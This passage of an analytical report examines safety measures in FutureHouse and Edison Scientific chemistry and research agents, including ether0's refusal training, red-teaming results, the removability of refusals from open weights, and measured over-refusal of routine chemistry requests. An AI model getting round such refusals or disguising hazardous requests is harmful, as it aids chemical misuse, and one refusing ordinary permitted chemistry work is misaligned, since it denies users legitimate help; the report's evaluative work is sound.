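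The December post also has the fullest description of a safety filter on the agent. Caldas Ramos and Cox wrote that a "comprehensive safety system" helps Molecules refuse "unsafe queries related to controlled substances or other prohibited applications". "Controlled substances" often means regulated drugs, and they did not specify the other prohibited applications. They listed the system among the improvements to the agent, which suggests that the filtering in June was narrower, though they did not compare the two. They also wrote that the system maintains "full performance on legitimate chemistry research", but gave no refusal rates to support this.

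Edison Scientific's *Agents* lists a later version of Molecules, dated 8 April 2026, that can also write and run code and search the web. Bran and colleagues advised developers to reconsider safeguards as they add tools, as Edison did here. A check attached to one chemistry tool protects less when the agent can do similar work with its own code, so more depends on the filter that screens the request. Edison does not say in the list whether it changed that filter.

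### Kosmos

Edison's most ambitious product is Kosmos, an AI scientist launched on the day of the spinout (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025, *Kosmos*). Each run cost $200, with some free use for academics, and in a run Kosmos read about 1,500 papers and ran 42,000 lines of analysis code. Rodriques and Hinks reported that 79.4% of its conclusions were accurate and warned that it often chased statistically significant but irrelevant findings. As in the Phoenix launch, the caveats concern mistakes rather than misuse. Users can trace each conclusion to the code or passage behind it, which Rodriques and Hinks offered as a way to check the science. The same records could also help someone investigate misuse.

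By May 2026 Edison had rebuilt Kosmos as an agent that does nearly everything by writing code. Much of *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) is about security. Each agent works inside an isolated virtual computer, and Edison keeps passwords outside it and monitors and limits its traffic with other services. These measures protect customers' data and keep agents out of systems they should not reach, but they do not assess whether the research itself is dangerous.

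People now have to apply for access to the new Kosmos, which gives Edison a chance to vet them. White and colleagues say that academic groups have priority, but not what Edison checks. They also designed the platform to run on a customer's own premises, with little or no outgoing traffic. Drug companies want this to protect their secrets, but it presumably makes it harder for Edison to see what Kosmos is doing there, so the customer would have to monitor it. An established drug company is an unlikely source of misuse, and it has its own compliance staff.

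No usage policy from Edison has come to light, although a company with paying customers almost certainly has one.

### What became of the non-profit argument

Rodriques's 2023 argument from non-profit status no longer applies to the agents. Edison Scientific has raised $70 million in a round led by two venture capital firms. FutureHouse describes the two organisations as independent, with separate governance, but their leadership overlaps. Edison lists Rodriques as chief executive of both, and he and White could bring the same priorities to Edison if they chose to.

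The record does not show that safety got worse after the move. FutureHouse, the non-profit, released Phoenix to the public with no published safety review, and Edison, the for-profit company, published the more detailed account of a filter. A company also has a commercial reason to be careful, because a scandal would frighten off drug companies, and its payment records make customers easier to identify. This does not show that Edison is safer than FutureHouse was, but it suggests that legal form mattered less than Rodriques's 2023 argument implied. When Rodriques and White announced the spinout, they promised strict controls against self-dealing and conflicts of interest but did not describe any control over which capabilities Edison may release.

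## The ether0 chemistry model: refusals and red-teaming, June 2025 to 2026

FutureHouse released the chemistry model ether0 on 5 June 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) and run or alter the model without FutureHouse's supervision. Edison Scientific can tighten the filter on the agent Phoenix at any time because it controls the service that Phoenix runs on, but FutureHouse has no such control over downloaded copies of ether0. The monitoring and filtering on FutureHouse's platform covered people who used ether0 through Phoenix, but any safeguard on downloaded copies had to be part of the model.

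### What ether0 learned

FutureHouse built ether0 by training a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters, from the French company Mistral, to answer chemistry questions with a molecule or a reaction. Most of this training was reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems, according to *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, the preprint Narayanan, Braza and colleagues released with the model. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores each one, and training then makes answers like the best ones more likely. For example, if a problem asks for a small change that makes a molecule more soluble in water, the program estimates the proposed molecule's solubility and checks that it is chemically plausible. On release, ether0 did better at designing molecules than the leading general-purpose models and than four chemists working without reference sources.

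About 6,000 of the problems, less than 1%, concerned hazards. ether0 had to pick out molecules by their safety classification, such as carcinogen, in 5,687 multiple-choice questions. Another 342 questions were about LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals.

Drug designers need this knowledge because medicines should not be toxic to patients. Narayanan and colleagues give an example in the model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights: asking ether0 to modify a molecule to remove its acute toxicity. But a model that has learned what makes a molecule less toxic has also learned something about what makes it more toxic. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) describes how a drug-discovery team changed its own software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules,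 including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be even more toxic. The team did not test the new compounds for safety reasons, so the predictions may have been wrong.

### Refusal training and the OPCW schedules

Rodriques and White signed the release post, in which Narayanan and colleagues wrote that they had "primarily considered internationally controlled compounds" and that ether0 would generally refuse to design them. The model card lists refusal training for chemicals on OPCW schedules 1 and 2, and for requests on topics such as making explosives or poisons. Rodriques has made no known separate statement about these safeguards.

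The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into these schedules partly by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as nerve agents, or as weapon ingredients. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients that have some legitimate uses but are not produced commercially on a large scale. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, some of which armies used as weapons in the First World War. The card does not mention Schedule 3, and FutureHouse gave no reason for leaving it out, but a model that refused to discuss common industrial chemicals would be much less useful to chemists.

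FutureHouse waited until the last phase of training to teach ether0 to refuse certain requests, partly so that this would not limit what the model explored while learning chemistry. Before this phase, Narayanan and colleagues write, ether0 was "capable of aiding a user with unsafe chemistry tasks". They assembled plainly dangerous requests and questions that looked like ordinary training problems but involved known chemical weapons. As a control, they included harmless questions with alarming words, such as a request for a compound with no deadly properties.

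Narayanan and colleagues trained ether0 to refuse dangerous requests by adding a ready-made refusal, with a reward of 1, to each group of four answers from the model. They needed the added refusal because training scored each answer relative to its group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the model never refused, all four answers would get a reward of 0 and it would learn nothing from them. With the refusal added, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The refusal then scores (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each of the other answers scores −0.5, so training makes refusals more likely. This phase lasted 120 steps and mixed dangerous requests with ordinary chemistry problems.

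### The red-teaming that the post mentions

In the release post, Narayanan and colleagues also said that they had "red-teamed the open-weights model as reported in our manuscript". The preprint issued at release contains one result that fits, though it does not call this red-teaming. After safety training, ether0 refused 80% of unsafe questions, with no meaningful loss of ability on the chemistry tasks measured. A chart compares its performance on each task before and after the safety training.

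A second version of the paper, the preprint *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025), lists its authors in a different order. Its main text does not describe the safety training or the 80% result. It may describe the model before safety training, since the preprint's benchmarks predate that training, according to the model card.

Asking a model unsafe questions and counting its refusals is a simple form of red-teaming, so the post may well refer to this test. But the published account is too brief to show how well the safeguard works. It does not give the number of questions. Eight refusals out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, whereas 800 out of 1,000 would put it between about 77% and 82%. The account also does not give separate results for chemical weapons and other dangers, or the share of harmless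 control questions that ether0 refused, and it does not mention anyone rewording a refused question to get an answer.

Even if the 80% figure is accurate, ether0 failed to refuse one in five unsafe questions. Some of those answers may have been wrong or useless, but Narayanan and colleagues do not assess them.

The test also doesn't measure whether the refusals survive when someone alters the model, which is a particular problem with open weights. Campbell and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that people who run a model on their own hardware can switch off a content filter. Refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model's parameters, but further training can weaken it, and ether0's licence allows anyone to train the model further. Because ether0 learned chemistry before it learned to refuse, weakening the refusals need not damage its chemistry. FutureHouse also cannot recall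 copies that people have already downloaded. Other developers of open-weight models face the same difficulty, and the field still has unsolved technical problems in managing these risks (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, March 2026).

The refusals can still be useful. Campbell and colleagues divide potential attackers by their resources, from laypeople to states that can recruit experts and build their own models. A refusal may well stop a layperson who downloads ether0 and asks it for a poison, but it would do much less against someone who knows how to retrain a model.

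### Known poisons and practical skill

FutureHouse also argued that ether0 posed little risk even without refusals. In the model card, Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that ether0 "can modulate toxicity", but say that the structures of toxic and narcotic compounds are generally known. They add that on practical tasks such as purification, the model helps no more than a web search or a language model of similar size.

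The wording seems to be White's. The account whitead, apparently his, added the line about explosives and poisons in an edit titled *Added additional notes on safety*. The same edit changed "we do not consider this a significant safety risk" to the stronger claim "we do not consider this a safety risk", without adding new evidence for it.

The argument from known structures holds only for known poisons. Anyone can find the structure of a nerve agent in an encyclopedia, so a model that supplies it adds nothing. But ether0's main purpose is to design molecules, including new ones. The 2023 paper by Campbell and colleagues, including White, focused on the design of new hazardous molecules. The schedules also help little here, because a new compound may fall outside them. The training against requests for poisons might still work, at least if users reveal that they want a poison.

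A better argument for low risk is that someone would still have to make and test a new molecule, which is close to Rodriques's point about physical work in biology. Most attackers would have little reason to bother when known poisons are deadly enough.

ether0 has also lost its lead. Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2026), in *MOLRGEN*, asked 13 open models to design molecules that bind to particular proteins and have other desirable properties. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of 48 molecules from ether0 scored 0.62 on average, against 0.70 for Google's general-purpose model Gemma 4. On a subset of 100 tasks, a specialised design program that the researchers trained separately for each task scored 0.80, and Gemma 4 scored 0.71. These scores concern drug design and are only computer estimates, but they suggest that removing ether0 from the internet would now make little difference to what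 people can do.

The claim about practical work is plausible because ether0 answers with a molecule or a reaction, so it cannot talk a beginner through a purification. Its training also removed most of its ability to hold a conversation, and it often confuses two common amino acids, lysine and glutamic acid, when users name them. However, Narayanan and colleagues do not report any test of uplift.

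The claim also applies only to ether0 on its own. The model trained on 67,252 problems in which it had to propose a reaction to make a given molecule from purchasable ingredients. This is planning rather than bench skill, but other software can build on it. FutureHouse made ether0 one of the tools in its Phoenix agent, and a safety case for Phoenix would have to consider what the tools can do together. Much of the evidence on whether the need for practical skill protects against misuse comes from biology, so it may not apply to chemistry.

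### Withholding hazardous data

Removing a model's refusals cannot expose hazardous knowledge it never learned. The simplest way to keep a model from learning about hazardous molecules is to leave them out of its training data. Campbell and colleagues objected that a good model can still predict how hazardous molecules behave by extrapolating from ordinary ones. Leaving out the data gives developers no control over how accurate those predictions are. Campbell and colleagues proposed keeping the hazardous entries but adding random errors, or noise, to them. They wanted a dataset that researchers could share openly and that would train models to predict well for ordinary molecules and badly for hazardous ones.

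The effect of noise depends on where it is added. A model's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much predictions differ between models trained on different samples. Adding noise to the measured values increases the variance but leaves the average prediction roughly right, and Campbell and colleagues found this insufficient on its own. Replacing each hazardous molecule with a similar one, while keeping the original measurement, increases both bias and variance. It also pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which is useful because the most dangerous molecules have extreme values.

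They tried this on a simple curve, on artificial data and on measurements of whether molecules prefer an oily liquid to water, treating the highest of those measurements as if they were hazardous. Leaving out the data generally worked well, despite their objection to it. Adding noise to the molecules had a similar effect and let them adjust its strength. They did not test either method on toxicity data, so the results show that the idea can work but not that it would keep a model from learning about poisons.

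FutureHouse did the opposite with ether0 and trained it on hazard questions. There are good reasons for that choice. Campbell and colleagues themselves say that accurate toxicity predictions help prevent accidental harm, and a drug-design model that knows nothing about toxicity might propose a poison by mistake. The hazard data also came from a public database, so a capable person could train the knowledge into a model that lacked it. But that person would have to gather the data and pay for the training, whereas ether0 already has the knowledge. FutureHouse could have left out only the questions about the most toxic compounds. Narayanan and colleagues do not report trying this, so it is hard to know how much less useful ether0 would have been.

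### Refusals of harmless requests

The refusal training also led to over-refusal, which FutureHouse's own tests did not show. Formont and colleagues tested ether0 on 1,000 standard molecular design prompts, and it refused at least once on 983 of them, citing harmful or prohibited substances. After looking at the refusals, the researchers judged them largely unwarranted.

The count of 983 prompts refused at least once is high because the researchers put each prompt to the model many times. The model refused about 11% of the attempts to generate a molecule, or one in nine, which is the more useful figure for a chemist who asks once. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance of refusal, the probability of at least one refusal in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.89ⁿ, which reaches 98% at 35 attempts. Formont and colleagues do not say how many attempts lie behind the 983, but their main results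 use up to 48 per prompt. With 48 independent attempts, about four prompts in 1,000 would never be refused. The actual number was 17, which suggests that some prompts trigger refusals more often than others.

When Formont and colleagues asked ether0 to predict numerical values for a molecule's properties, it refused about 40% of the time. FutureHouse did not train ether0 for that task, so the refusals matter less than they seem to. According to the model card, users can ask for a molecule with a certain acidity but not for the acidity of a given molecule. ether0 would probably have failed at many of these questions anyway, but a refusal that mentions harm gives the user the wrong reason.

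These findings are compatible with FutureHouse's report of no meaningful loss in performance. Narayanan and colleagues tested ether0 on the kinds of problem that appeared in its training, including in the safety phase, while Formont and colleagues used differently worded requests with different goals. One possible explanation is that ether0 learned to refuse partly when a question looked unfamiliar, since refusals were among the few replies in its training that contained no molecule. Nobody has published a test of this, and the share of control questions that ether0 refused would have been a useful clue.

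Larger models also refuse harmless scientific requests. In 2026, LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared 16 combinations of AI models and agent software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), and LatchBio concluded that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology. Many refusals came from separate filters that blocked a request before the model processed it.

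LatchBio sells software for biologists, so it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. The test is also not directly comparable with ether0's tests, because it covers biology and its hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words. At least some of the unsafe questions FutureHouse wrote for ether0 were explicit, such as a request for an extremely explosive molecule. ether0 might therefore refuse well under 80% of dangerous requests if users disguised them.
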